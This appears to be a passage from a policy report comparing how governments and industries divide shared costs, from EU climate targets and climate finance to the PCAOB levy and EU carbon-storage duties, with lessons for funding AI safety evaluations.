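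Both times, the contributions rose between draft and final plans, after the Commission had told individual countries what the formula implied for them. This is the best evidence in the four cases that a published formula can raise voluntary contributions, but it isn't conclusive. Solar and wind power were getting cheaper throughout, and after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine governments also wanted to replace Russian gas. Britain, whose renewable share was below the European average, left the EU between the first two assessments, which raised the average without any new construction. Governments may also submit cautious drafts because they expect the Commission to ask for more.

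The later gap opened because the EU raised its target to 42.5 per cent in 2023, not because countries went back on their promises. When contributions are voluntary, a group has to collect new pledges from every member each time the total changes. Binding percentages would have raised every country's share automatically. This difference matters for AI safety, where the total will probably need frequent revision. The European procedure is also prone to delay. Belgium, Estonia and Poland had not submitted their final updated plans when the Commission published its assessment in May 2025, almost a year after the deadline.

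### Binding shares of an emissions total

The same governments accepted binding national shares for another target. The Effort Sharing Regulation requires total emissions from road transport, buildings, farming, waste and small industry to fall to 40 per cent below their 2005 level by 2030. It divides the cut mainly by income per person, with adjustments for richer countries where cuts would be expensive. Bulgaria has to cut 10 per cent, while Germany, Sweden, Denmark, Finland and Luxembourg have to cut 50 per cent.

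Each country receives a limit for every year. If it emits less, it can save part of the difference or sell it to another country. Germany, for example, exceeded its limits under an earlier version of the rules and bought allowances for more than 11 million tonnes from Bulgaria, Czechia and Hungary. If a country emits more than it can cover, the excess plus 8 per cent is deducted from its limit for the next year, so an excess of 10 million tonnes lowers that limit by 10.8 million. The UN, by contrast, charges no interest on late dues.

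Binding shares have not removed the gap, however. The national plans that the Commission assessed in 2025 implied a cut of about 38 per cent in these sectors, two percentage points short of the target. A Council of the EU document puts total greenhouse gas emissions in 2030 at 53.3 to 54.3 per cent below 1990 levels, compared with a target of 55 per cent. So the EU was about as close to its effort-sharing target as to its renewables target, even though countries chose their own contributions only for renewables. This does not show that either method works better, because replacing old boilers and petrol cars is harder than building solar farms. The methods differ in how they handle a shortfall. Under effort sharing, the Commission knows which countries are over their limits and by how many tonnes, and those countries have to buy allowances or cut more.

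### A hundred billion dollars with no shares

At the Copenhagen climate summit in 2009, developed countries committed to mobilise $100 billion a year by 2020 to help poorer countries reduce emissions and adapt to climate change. The commitment was joint, according to the G20 Research Group. Neither it nor any later agreement specified how much each country would provide.

Rich countries missed the 2020 deadline for their $100 billion climate finance goal. *Rich nations met $100 bn climate finance goal two years late* (2024) reports figures from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that tracks the money. Rich countries provided $89.6 billion in 2021 and first passed the goal in 2022, with $115.9 billion. In the OECD's earlier figures, the total for 2020 was $83.3 billion, which left a shortfall of $16.7 billion that no particular country was responsible for covering.

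To address the shortfall, Canada and Germany collected new pledges from other donors before the 2021 climate summit in Glasgow. They also published a plan projecting that the total would reach $100 billion in 2023, but they did not say who should fill the gap. Donors reached the total earlier than projected.

Researchers have calculated the shares that governments avoided setting. The World Resources Institute found in 2021 that the United States, Australia and Canada each gave less than half of their fair share, based on the size of their economies and their emissions, according to E&E News' *5 things to know about the $100B climate aid infusion*. *A fair share of climate finance*, by the British think tank ODI, also takes population into account and identifies the countries that fall short. Its 2023 edition makes a similar calculation for a separate promise to double the money for adaptation.

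These estimates let campaigners compare countries, but a government can reject a formula it never agreed to. The United States would have a large share under any of these measures because its emissions are high and it has the largest economy and population of the donor countries. The president also needs Congress to approve the money, and E&E News writes that American governments have consistently struggled to get climate funds through Congress. An AI company's chief executive has fewer obstacles to paying but could dispute an outsider's formula just as easily.

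### What counts as a dollar

Donors and recipients also never agreed on how to count the money. The OECD's total of $115.9 billion for 2022 consists of $91.6 billion in public money, $2.4 billion in export credits and $21.9 billion in private investment that public money helped to attract. About 69 per cent of the public money was loans, which the OECD counts at full value even though borrowers have to repay them.

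A donor might lend a country $100 million at a low interest rate, saving it $30 million compared with borrowing from a bank. The OECD's method would count the loan as $100 million, while a method that counts only the help the country received would count it as $30 million. The anti-poverty charity Oxfam used a method closer to the second and put the true value of climate finance in 2022 at no more than $35 billion. The donors exceeded their goal by 16 per cent under the OECD's method, but provided at most about a third of it under Oxfam's.

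A stricter definition can produce an even bigger difference. In 2015, the OECD estimated that climate finance had reached $62 billion in 2014. India's finance ministry replied that the only hard figure was the $2.2 billion that special climate funds had paid out. Much of the disagreement was about whether to count aid that governments would have given anyway if the project also helped with the climate.

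Because no donor had an individual share, all of them had an interest in a generous definition of what counted toward the total. A division rule would have changed that, since a country paying in grants would have objected if another met its share with loans.

At the Baku summit in November 2024, governments set a new goal of at least $300 billion a year by 2035, "with developed country Parties taking the lead", but again gave no country a share. They also allowed more kinds of money to count, including lending by development banks that developing countries partly own, and voluntary contributions from developing countries themselves. Rising from $115.9 billion to $300 billion may therefore require less new effort than it would have under the old rules.

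The United States left the Paris Agreement in January 2026. If a rule had divided the total among donors, the departure would have left an orphan share that the other donors could argue about. Without such a rule, there is no share to reassign, so each remaining donor can claim that its own responsibility has not changed, even though recipients lose just as much.

### Paying for tests and vaccines

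The Access to COVID-19 Tools Accelerator, or ACT-Accelerator, was a partnership of health organisations that bought tests, treatments, vaccines and protective equipment for poorer countries. It depended on voluntary contributions and was $18.1 billion short in mid-2021. Devex's *ACT-Accelerator calls on G-7 to pay their fair share* describes how its finance group responded by developing a framework to "split the bill" among governments.

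The formula based each country's share on the size of its economy, which reflected its ability to pay, and on how much it would gain if the world economy recovered faster. A large exporter would gain more than a country that trades little. Devex's *ACT-A asks 55 countries for $16B amid significant underfunding* reports that the shares included a 20 per cent buffer in case some countries paid less than their share.

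A buffer is a gap-filling rule that works in advance. If the need is 100 and the organisers ask for 120, they can lose a sixth of that and still reach 100 without negotiating again after a country refuses. But countries that contribute in full then give a fifth more than they would need to if everyone contributed, and the buffer helps only when refusals are few.

Six countries met or exceeded their shares of the 2020–21 budget: Canada, Germany, Kuwait, Norway, Saudi Arabia and Sweden. Twenty gave none of theirs. The programme still received nearly $19 billion in 2021, and its coordinator at the World Health Organization (WHO), Bruce Aylward, said this encouraged it to ask for fair shares again.

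In February 2022, President Cyril Ramaphosa of South Africa and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway, who chaired the ACT-Accelerator's council, wrote to the leaders of 55 countries to ask for contributions. The programme needed about $23.4 billion. DevelopmentAid's *ACT-Accelerator calls for fair share-based financing of US$ 23 billion* explains that the countries' calculated shares covered $16.8 billion in grants, on the assumption that companies and philanthropies would give another $0.5 billion. Global Issues' *COVID-19* (2022) reported on 1 March that Germany was the first country to meet the new request, with $1.22 billion, or about 7 per cent of the $16.8 billion.

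At the beginning of October, after the budget period had ended, the programme still lacked $10.9 billion in public funding, according to Focus 2030, a French organisation that tracks development finance. If the $16.8 billion is the right comparison, governments had provided only about 35 per cent of it. The organisers could only publish the results and appeal to leaders again. Public comparison had little effect on most governments, as in the pledge-and-review experiments, and the WHO had no power to bill them the way it bills companies under a separate influenza scheme.

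### Whether a published formula raised payment

Of the four cases, the European plans came closest to their total, reaching about 96 per cent of it, and the ACT-Accelerator fell furthest short. Neither formula had legal force, so ranking the cases does not settle whether legal force matters.

| Case | Total | Division rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN regular budget, 2026 | $3.45 billion | Binding formula | 91% of dues expected |
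| EU renewables for 2030 | 42.5% of energy | Advisory formula | 41% planned |
| Climate finance, 2021 | $100 billion | None agreed | 90% provided |
| ACT-Accelerator, 2021–22 | $16.8 billion | Voluntary formula | About 35% provided |

The percentages also measure different things. Climate donors chose a round number they thought they could reach, and they could count loans, private investment and existing aid towards it. The ACT-Accelerator's organisers calculated what the work would cost and asked for grants within months. If they had asked only for what governments felt able to give, they would have reported a much smaller gap. When a target is easy to meet, any division rule will look successful, and so will having no rule.

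The benefits also went to different people. A country that builds wind farms gets the electricity and imports less fuel, so the European contributions were partly investments that governments wanted anyway. Money for the ACT-Accelerator went abroad while governments were still buying vaccines for their own citizens. By the spring of 2022, many voters in rich countries considered the pandemic nearly over, and the war in Ukraine was drawing on the same aid budgets. These conditions could have made the formula fail even if governments found it persuasive.

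It is also hard to know what the six countries that met their shares would have given without a formula. Norway, Sweden and Germany are generally generous donors, and some governments had contributed before the finance group published its framework. Organisers tend to publish fair shares when a fund is already in trouble, so formulas will often coincide with large funding gaps that they did not cause.

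The agreements also differ in who adopted the rule. UN members vote on the scale of assessments, and European governments approved the reference formula before they announced their contributions. The ACT-Accelerator's formula came from a working group of the body that was asking for the money, and most of the 55 countries had never agreed to it. This may explain some of the difference in results. If so, it is a reason to let AI companies help choose a formula before anyone calculates their shares.

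The history of a single group is better evidence than the ranking because its members stay roughly the same. The EU's draft and final plans suggest a modest effect, of one to three percentage points of renewable energy at most. The UN's accounts suggest that the effect is limited even when a formula is binding. The UN's formula has been binding since the organisation began, but the money it receives from the United States, its largest contributor, still rises and falls with American politics. A formal test would compare what the same donors gave to two similar funds before and after just one of the funds published shares. Governments could have run such a test during the pandemic, when several health funds were appealing to the same donors, but nobody appears to have done so.

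## Industries that share the cost of a common safety body or fund

A company usually depends on something that others can withhold, such as a licence, a supply of materials or an auditor's signature, whereas a government that withholds its UN dues keeps its seat. Several industries that share the cost of a safety body or fund use this dependence to make companies pay. Influenza manufacturers also share such a cost, and they come closest to facing a requirement that sets only the total, but their rule makes little use of this dependence.

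### Influenza manufacturers and the WHO

In 2011 the WHO's member states adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. It is built around the Global Influenza Surveillance and Response System, a network of laboratories that collects influenza viruses from around the world. Companies use the network's viruses and data to make vaccines, tests and drugs. In return, the WHO asks them to pay it a yearly sum equal to half of the network's running costs. The WHO's *Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework*, a plan for 2024 to 2030, puts those costs at about $56.5 million in 2010, so the companies together owe $28 million a year. The WHO spends most of this money on helping countries prepare for a pandemic and keeps part in reserve.

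The member states did not set each company's share. WHO's *PIP Framework Partnership Contribution* mentions only principles, such as equity and attention to each manufacturer's nature and capacities. The industry and WHO then developed a formula, which WHO's 2016 review of the framework describes. Each company places itself in one of 23 bands according to its average yearly sales of influenza products. Each band has a weight, and a company's share of the total is its weight divided by the sum of all companies' weights.

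If the weights add up to 200, a company with a weight of 10 owes a twentieth of the $28 million total, or $1.4 million. If a competitor with a weight of 40 drops out, the same company owes 10/160 of the total, or $1.75 million, although its own sales have not changed. Manufacturers complained about these fluctuations and told the reviewers they would rather pay a set amount. They also objected that the average still included 2009, a pandemic year, alongside the three most recent years.

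The review gives the early results, with the money received by March 2016.

| Year | Organisations contacted | Questionnaires returned | Contributors identified | Received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 163 | 43 | 24 | $18.1 million |
| 2013 | 194 | 89 | 32 | $27.5 million |
| 2014 | 250 | 102 | 42 | $27.0 million |
| 2015 | 256 | 90 | 39 | $18.8 million |

Payments in 2012 were voluntary because the formula had not yet taken effect. They came to only about 65 per cent of $28 million, though IFPMA (2013), the association of large drug companies, called them "a major advance". In 2013, under the formula, the WHO received about 98 per cent. This is unusually direct evidence that a division rule can raise payment, since the same industry was paying for the same thing. But some of the increase came from finding eight more contributors, and companies might have paid more in the second year anyway.

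Most of the shortfall in 2015 came from one major contributor that paid late. WHO's *Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework* (2023), a progress report, shows that by June 2023 the WHO had received between 97 and 99 per cent of the money due for every year from 2013 to 2021. But only 55 per cent of the 2021 total and 52 per cent of the 2022 total arrived in the year of the invoice. Late payment disrupts the work the money funds. In 2016, for example, the WHO had to release project funds in several tranches because some manufacturers had not paid by the end of 2015.

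The WHO has no legal means of collecting these debts. According to the review, it can only negotiate skilfully and hope that a company fears public embarrassment, although governments can put pressure on their own manufacturers. The review attributes the high payment rate to the industry's role in designing the formula. The amounts are also small for large drug companies, which need the network's viruses every year. In separate contracts, manufacturers promise the WHO vaccines or other supplies for a future pandemic, and a company that keeps refusing to sign one can eventually lose access to virus samples. The review recommended similar escalating steps for companies that don't pay their contributions.

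Finding out who should pay has been harder than getting known contributors to pay. Fewer than half of the organisations contacted each year returned the questionnaire, and the WHO cannot send any invoices until it has adequate information from all contributors. Some campaigners and industry representatives believe that not every company that should contribute does so. WHO's *PIP Framework Partnership Contribution Questionnaire 2026* (2026) defines a contributor as a company that has made influenza products and used the network at any time in the past 15 years. A company therefore can't avoid paying simply by leaving the network after developing a product with its help. Makers of diagnostic tests, many of whom seldom use the network, consider a yearly bill unfair.

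The total has hardly changed. The framework allows it to change with the network's running costs, which a survey for the 2016 review estimated at roughly $122 million. Under the framework's own principle, companies would contribute half of that, or $61 million. The estimate is rough because only 19 laboratories had supplied complete data. The WHO's advisers were discussing a new level and a new formula in 2023, but the total is still $28 million. Companies have been paying nearly all of that amount, but if the survey was even approximately right, it is less than half of what the principle would require.

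### Listed companies and the audit regulator

Publicly traded American companies pay for the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects and disciplines the firms that audit them. Congress created it in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets, approves its budget each year. Ho (2026), in *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending*, puts the 2026 budget at $362.1 million. A levy called the accounting support fee covers $306 million of this. Companies owe $280.3 million of the levy, and brokers and dealers owe the other $25.7 million.

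Each company's share is its average market value over the previous year divided by the total market value of all the companies that pay. PCAOB's *Frequently Asked Questions* explain that companies worth $75 million or less are exempt. Investment funds are exempt up to $500 million, and only a tenth of a larger fund's value counts. If the counted values added up to $60 trillion, a manufacturer worth $1 billion would owe about $4,700, a fund of the same size about $470, and a technology company worth $3 trillion about $14 million. A company that grew from $75 million to $76 million would go from owing nothing to owing about $355, so the sharp exemption threshold does little harm at such a low rate.

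Market value is also easy to measure. The PCAOB takes the figures from commercial data services, so it doesn't have to wait for questionnaires. Few companies would want to look less valuable to investors to reduce their share. A company that thinks its share is wrong has 60 days to ask for a correction.

Companies that pay late owe 6 per cent interest after 30 days, and non-payment is a violation of law that the PCAOB can report to the SEC, according to the PCAOB's *Accounting Support Fee*. But the most effective penalty is probably that a company's auditor may not sign an unqualified opinion, the standard confirmation that the accounts are sound, while any fee is past due. A company could be unable to file proper accounts because of a debt of a few thousand dollars. The rule allows a short exception, once per fee, for a company that urgently needs the opinion for a filing. The PCAOB publishes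 a list of companies that have paid, so an auditor can check in minutes.

A company that stops being publicly traded after the PCAOB calculates the year's fees still owes its fee for that year. Some bankrupt companies owe nothing, and because the total is fixed, the other companies cover their shares. The extra cost to each is negligible because thousands of companies pay.

The Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes American accounting rules, relied heavily on voluntary contributions until the 2002 law replaced them with a mandatory fee, PLANSPONSOR reported when the first bills went out. The fee uses the same levy system, and the PCAOB now collects it too.

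### Brokers and FINRA

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that oversees American brokerage firms under the SEC's supervision. It charges its members set rates instead of dividing a fixed total. The main recurring fees depend on a firm's revenue, number of registered staff and trading volume. The revenue fee is a flat $1,200 on the first $1 million, then a percentage that varies by revenue band. The percentage is lower on revenue between $100 million and $5 billion than on revenue between $25 million and $50 million, so a medium-sized firm can pay a larger fraction of its revenue than a very large one.

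If firms' revenue and trading both fall, FINRA receives less, but the PCAOB would still bill companies for its whole approved budget. FINRA has covered deficits from its reserves, and from 2022 it phased in higher fees. Rates set in advance are easier for firms to plan around, which is what the influenza manufacturers wanted, but the regulator then carries the risk of a shortfall.

After 21 days' notice, FINRA can suspend a firm that does not pay its fees. This is a serious threat, because federal law requires nearly all brokers that deal with the public to belong to FINRA. But in *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court ruled in November 2024 that FINRA probably could not expel a firm through an expedited procedure before the SEC had reviewed the decision. Although the case concerned misconduct rather than unpaid fees, a similar private body for AI would be in a stronger legal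 position if a public agency made the final decision on excluding a company.

### Banks and the Single Resolution Fund

Banks in the euro area have paid into the Single Resolution Fund, which exists to help close or restructure failing banks without using taxpayers' money. EU law required the fund to reach at least 1 per cent of covered deposits, the bank deposits that national schemes guarantee, by the end of 2023. The target therefore rose as these deposits grew. Officials initially expected it to be about €55 billion, but the fund held about €78 billion when it reached the target.

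The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency, divided each year's amount among the banks by taking each bank's liabilities and subtracting its own capital and covered deposits. It multiplied the result by a risk factor between 0.8 and 1.5, then scaled all the bills to add up to the required total. For example, if two banks of equal size must raise €10 million, and one has the highest risk factor and the other the lowest, the riskier bank pays 1.5/2.3 of the total, or €6.5 million, and the safer one pays €3.5 million. The smallest banks paid a lump sum of between €1,000 and €50,000, which spared them most of the calculation.

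Each bank's bill depended on every other bank's confidential figures, so no bank could check its own. The German bank LBBW challenged its bill for 2017, and in 2020 the EU's General Court annulled the bill because it found the method inherently opaque. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, rejected that reasoning in July 2021. It held that the Board could protect other banks' business secrets as long as it gave each bank enough information, for example in anonymised form, to understand its bill. LBBW still won because the Board's explanation did not meet even this standard.

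Banks have also challenged the yearly total. EU law limits one year's contributions to 12.5 per cent of the fund's final target. In April 2024 the General Court annulled the 2022 bill of the Franco-Belgian bank Dexia because the Board had exceeded this limit. When shares are calculated from a total, an error in the total gives every member grounds to contest its share.

The secrecy problem would be worse among AI companies because there are so few of them. If only OpenAI and Anthropic divided a known total by computing power, each could work out the other's exact figure from its own figure and its bill. With six companies, each would learn only the sum for the other five. Broad bands like the WHO's would hide more but make the shares less precise. Market value avoids the problem for listed companies because it is already public, but like total revenue, it would also count a company's other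 businesses.

Once the Single Resolution Fund was full, the Board stopped collecting regular contributions. A bank that opens afterwards may benefit from a fund that its competitors paid for. A safety fund for AI would probably still need yearly payments, since each new generation of models needs testing.

### Nuclear operators and another operator's accident

The Price-Anderson Act makes American nuclear operators share the cost of an accident after it has happened. Congress passed the law in 1957 and added this cost sharing in 1975. Each operator of a large power reactor must buy $500 million of liability insurance for its own site. If an accident causes more damage than that, every operator owes up to about $158 million for each of its reactors, in instalments of at most about $25 million a year. These are the amounts set in 2023, and they rise with inflation. With about 95 reactors, these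 payments could total roughly $15 billion.

Reactors below 100 megawatts of electrical capacity are exempt, and a group of small modular reactors can count as one reactor. Above that size, the maximum payment is the same for every reactor, whatever its safety record. The operator that caused the accident pays no more into the shared layer than any other operator. Operators must show in advance that they could pay a year's instalment, and they need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to keep running.

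Price-Anderson caps what operators owe for each reactor and lets the total vary. If ten reactors closed, the shared layer would shrink by about $1.6 billion, but the cap for each remaining reactor would stay the same. If damage exceeded both layers, Congress would have to decide who paid the rest. No accident has yet used up an operator's own insurance, so nobody knows how readily operators would pay for a competitor's accident. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 led to payments of about $71 million, well within the plant's insurance at the time.

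Because nuclear operators may have to share the cost of an accident, each has a reason to care how the others run their plants. After Three Mile Island, the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and rates plants and shares lessons among them. Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about it *Hostages of Each Other*. The operators also feared that another accident anywhere would turn the public and regulators against nuclear power as a whole, and this fear was probably a stronger motive than the risk of a payment they had never had to make. A shared liability fund for AI companies would be much smaller, since six companies paying $158 million each would raise less than $1 billion.

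### What made companies pay

| Scheme | Amount | Base | Small firms | If a firm does not pay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHO influenza framework | $28 million a year | Influenza sales, in 23 bands | Lower sales bands | Negotiation, publicity | 97–99% collected, about half on time |
| PCAOB | $306 million in 2026 | Market value for companies, capital for brokers | Companies exempt up to $75 million | Interest, no clean audit opinion | Covers most of the budget |
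| FINRA | No fixed total | Revenue, staff, trading | Flat $1,200 on first $1 million of revenue | Suspension | Higher fees from 2022 |
| Single Resolution Fund | 1% of covered deposits | Liabilities adjusted for risk | Lump sums | Legal penalties | Target reached, with lawsuits |
| Price-Anderson | About $15 billion after an accident | Number of reactors | Exempt below 100 megawatts | Possible loss of licence | Never needed |

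Withholding something valuable seems to work best when it happens automatically. The PCAOB doesn't have to sue a company over an unpaid $4,700, because the company's own auditor refuses to sign its audit until it pays. A legislature could attach a similar condition to the yearly AI audits Illinois already requires, and forbid the auditor to complete its report until the developer has paid its share of an evaluation fund. A developer that cared little about the audit could skip both the audit and the payment, so the state would still need to penalise developers that went without an audit.

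The WHO's experience shows that companies may eventually pay without a legal threat, at least when the sums are small and the companies helped write the rule. Slow payment is a bigger problem for evaluators, who may have only weeks to test a model, than for a programme that trains laboratory staff over several years. An AI fund could deal with late payments by collecting each year's money before the year begins or holding a reserve.

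Most of these payments are tiny compared with the payers' revenue. The Single Resolution Fund's levies came to billions of euros a year and led to years of litigation, while a company that owes the PCAOB a few thousand dollars has little reason to hire a lawyer. A levy to fund a few hundred AI evaluators would burden the largest companies about as little as the PCAOB fee does. Reserving a fifth of the industry's computing power would cost far more, and these schemes provide no evidence that companies would accept it as quietly.

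### When the examined pay the examiner

Companies choose and pay their own auditors, which gives auditors a reason to avoid findings that could lose them the client. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative with several hundred industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants normally hired the auditors who measured their pollution, and published the results in 2013. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a pollution reading met the legal standard, and the plants reduced their pollution.

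The experiment changed how auditors were chosen, paid and checked all at once, so pooled payment may account for only part of the improvement. Repeat measurements alone might have made auditors more honest. The experiment is still better evidence for AI evaluation than the opinions of companies or evaluators, because both have an interest in the answer.

Pooled funding also raises the question of who controls the budget. The PCAOB is well protected from the companies that fund it, since none of them can reduce its income by refusing to pay, and the audit firms it disciplines provide only a small part of its money through registration and annual fees. It is more vulnerable to the government, which oversees its budget. According to King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin* (2026), SEC chairman Paul Atkins said the fee companies pay "functions as a tax" and called budget oversight a crucial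 check on the PCAOB's authority. The total fee fell from $374.9 million in 2025 to $306 million in 2026, and the PCAOB expected to lose 47 staff, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB to tighten budget in 2026*.

Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reports that the PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, was forced out in July 2025 and that disciplinary cases fell from 51 to 37 that year. Penalties halved to $17.6 million, though Cornerstone Research's *Executive Summary of Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* (2026) notes that this was still above the average for 2020 to 2024. The budget cut came afterwards, so it cannot explain the drop in enforcement, but both may reflect the same change of political priorities. Government-wide spending limits also apply to the PCAOB, although taxpayers don't fund it, so the SEC's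 *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026) holds back 5.7 per cent of the 2026 budget, or $20.6 million.

FINRA is more open to pressure from its funders, because the firms it disciplines provide most of its income and elect some of its governors. But governors from outside the industry outnumber those from inside it, and the SEC must approve FINRA's rules. FINRA also keeps the fines it collects, which could give it a reason to impose more, so it restricts how it may spend that money.

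A pooled body is more vulnerable when it has few funders. The PCAOB collects fees from thousands of companies, so one company's threat to withhold its fee would barely affect it, but one manufacturer's late payment left the WHO with a large shortfall in its 2015 income. An AI evaluation body that received half of its money from a single developer would have good reason to fear offending that developer, even if the money came through a common fund. Capping each developer's share or holding a large reserve would reduce this dependence.

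A pool also does little to make evaluators independent if each company still picks its own. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has to please the company, even if the pool pays. The body that holds the money would therefore also need to assign evaluators and require companies to give them access. METR refuses payment from AI companies for its risk assessments but still depends on their permission to see unreleased models.

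## Industries that must jointly provide physical capacity

An evaluation fund can collect every payment on time and still fail because there are too few evaluators to hire. Two schemes require companies to provide capacity instead of money. Oil and gas producers in the European Union must provide underground storage for carbon dioxide, and electricity suppliers in much of the United States must cover their share of the generating capacity needed at peak demand. Each scheme uses a formula to divide an industry total among companies, as a requirement to supply evaluators or reserve chips would.

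### Carbon storage in Europe

The European Union's Net-Zero Industry Act of 2024 sets a 2030 target of 50 million tonnes of injection capacity, the amount of carbon dioxide that storage sites can take in each year. Cement and lime works need such sites because they would emit carbon dioxide even if they stopped burning fossil fuels. But developers hesitate to build storage until they have customers, and the factories that would be those customers don't want to buy capture equipment until they have somewhere to send the gas.

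The Act is meant to break this deadlock by making oil and gas producers go first. Ardiff and Sundvor, whose organisation supports the duty, argue that legislators chose these producers for their geological knowledge and infrastructure, not to punish them. The Act then divides the work among them by past output.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1477* (2025) sets the formula for each company's share. The formula divides the company's oil and gas production in the EU from 2020 to 2023 by the total for all the companies that owe capacity, then multiplies the result by 50 million tonnes. A company with 2 per cent of the total production owes 1 million tonnes a year.

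*Commission Decision (EU) 2025/1479* (2025) lists 44 companies that owe capacity and more than 100 that do not. Each exempt company produced less than 610,000 tonnes of oil equivalent over the four years, and together they accounted for 5 per cent of EU production. Because the total is fixed, exempting them raises each other company's share by about 5 per cent. The shares range from 6.35 million tonnes for the Dutch producer NAM to 160,000 for a small Polish company. Argus Media calculates that the six largest make up half of the total. In its *Statement in reaction to the Delegated Regulation* (2025), the industry association IOGP Europe called the threshold unfair to the companies above it.

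The Commission applies the threshold to each legal entity rather than each corporate group, so Eni and Vermilion have subsidiaries on both lists. Ownership also complicates the question of how much a group owes. ExxonMobil's two directly named subsidiaries owe 730,000 tonnes, according to taz's *Unbequeme Klimaschutzvorgaben*. Valori's *ExxonMobil porta l'Unione europea in arbitrato sull'obbligo di stoccaggio di CO2* reports that the research group SOMO puts the share linked to ExxonMobil at 5.07 million tonnes. Most of the difference probably comes from producers that ExxonMobil owns jointly with Shell, including NAM. The same question would arise under a rule for AI companies when an investor owns large stakes in several developers.

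Because the base years are over, no company can lower its share by producing less or splitting up. If a company ceases to exist before the end of 2030 or transfers its production licence, the share passes to the next licence holder. This prevents most orphan shares, but the regulation doesn't assign the share to anyone if nobody wants the licence, as could happen with an exhausted gas field.

### Building together or buying from others

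A company can develop storage alone or with partners, make an agreement with another company that owes capacity, or contract with an outside developer. The storage can be anywhere in the EU. This flexibility matters because the companies that owe the most are not always near the planned sites. The table compares the combined shares of companies registered in each country with the capacity that projects there might have by 2030, as listed in the European Commission's *Progress towards reaching the Union-wide target for CO2 injection capacity* (2026).

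| Country | Owed by its companies (million tonnes a year) | Capacity of reported projects |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 13.32 | 10.0 |
| Romania | 10.25 | 0.6 |
| Italy | 6.95 | 4.0 |
| Germany | 5.37 | None reported |
| Poland | 4.26 | None reported |
| Denmark | 4.14 | 11.5 |
| Other countries | 5.71 | 7.02 |
| Total | 50.00 | 33.12 |

Romanian producers could therefore pay for storage in Denmark, although a factory in Romania would still have to ship its carbon dioxide there. Even perfect trading would leave the group almost 17 million tonnes short.

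A country can also ask the Commission to exempt companies that produce there if its storage projects have permits and firm investment decisions, and if those projects have more capacity than the companies must provide in total for that production. By the end of 2028, the Commission must also check whether the required storage far exceeds what factories will be able to use. If it does, the country concerned can ask for a later deadline.

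### What the companies have planned

The Commission will accept a storage permit and at least one customer contract as proof of capacity. The permit must allow the company to inject the required amount for at least five years. Ardiff and Sundvor argue that this rule makes the 2030 deadline far more achievable, since a company doesn't need to have its site fully running by then. It also means the EU could report 50 million tonnes of capacity while some sites were still under construction.

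All 44 companies submitted plans in 2025, but only 16 confirmed the amounts assigned to them, and 25 explained how and by when they would provide their capacity. One reason may be the timetable. The Commission adopted the rules fixing the shares in May, but they did not take legal force until late July, after the 30 June deadline for plans.

The storage sites named in the plans could provide at most 29 million tonnes a year. Treating that as the sum of the pledges gives a pledge gap of 21 million, though some companies named sites without confirming that they would meet their shares. Fourteen sites appeared in more than one plan. Nineteen companies intended to use agreements with other companies that owed capacity, but only eight said which ones.

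Forecasts for 2030 vary.

| Estimate or stage of development | Million tonnes a year |
|---|---|
| Sites with permits in March 2026 | 3.54 |
| Additional sites that had applied for permits | 15.6 |
| Sites named in the companies' plans | At most 29 |
| Wood Mackenzie, for four of the companies | At most 32.5 |
| Oil and gas industry, June 2026 | 35 |
| Bellona | About 43 |

London Loves Business' *EU carbon storage target falls 35% short* (2026) reports that ExxonMobil, OMV Petrom, Shell and TotalEnergies commissioned the Wood Mackenzie study. All four are challenging the duty in court, directly or through subsidiaries. The study counts only storage that will be fully operational by the end of 2030, a stricter test than the Commission's. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Wood Mackenzie* reports that the study found less than 6 per cent of the target operating or under construction. Carbon Pulse's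 *Oil and gas industry cuts EU CO2 storage outlook to 35 Mt* (2026) gives the industry's own lower forecast of 35 million tonnes. Bellona, an environmental group that supports the duty, expects announced projects to reach the full 50 million tonnes nearer 2032, according to its *Annual Report 2026 Article 23* (2026). Both sides have an interest in their forecasts, but even Bellona expects the companies to miss the deadline.

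Storage is only one part of the chain. Governments knew of projects that might capture about 32 million tonnes a year by 2030, so part of the required storage capacity could go unused. IOGP Europe, an industry association, asks for rules that develop capture, transport and storage together in *Successful CCS deployment requires amending the Net-Zero Industry Act*. The Act's supporters reply that someone has to build first.

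### Fifteen lawsuits and an arbitration

In October 2025, 12 groups of producers brought 15 cases before the EU's courts. Together the groups owe more than 65 per cent of the total, according to Bellona's *Article 23 on Trial* (2026). Carbon Pulse's *Brussels presses oil and gas majors to move faster* (2026) counts 19 companies, probably because several sued jointly.

The producers argue that the burden is disproportionate and the deadline impossible. They object to a duty based on past production, particularly in years distorted by the pandemic and the energy crisis, and some ask why coal producers are exempt. Ardiff and Sundvor reply that coal producers lack the relevant expertise and that the litigants must show that the law is "manifestly inappropriate", which is difficult under EU law.

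The producers seek two remedies. If the court annulled the formula or the list of shares, the Commission would have to divide the total among all the companies again, which Bellona thinks could take years. If the court instead declared the duty inapplicable to one company, the others' shares would stay the same and that company's would become an orphan share, with no one responsible for it. Spreading NAM's 6.35 million tonnes over the other 43 companies would raise each of their shares by about 15 per cent, and they would probably sue over the increase.

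In a 2023 letter, the producers' association called the duty "crucial". Bellona stresses that the lawsuits came only after companies learned their shares. This fits the pattern in the climate negotiations of the 1990s, where parties often agreed on a principle but not on a formula. However, the association used the letter's title to ask for an "implementable and pragmatic" version of the law, so it may have supported something less strict than what it got.

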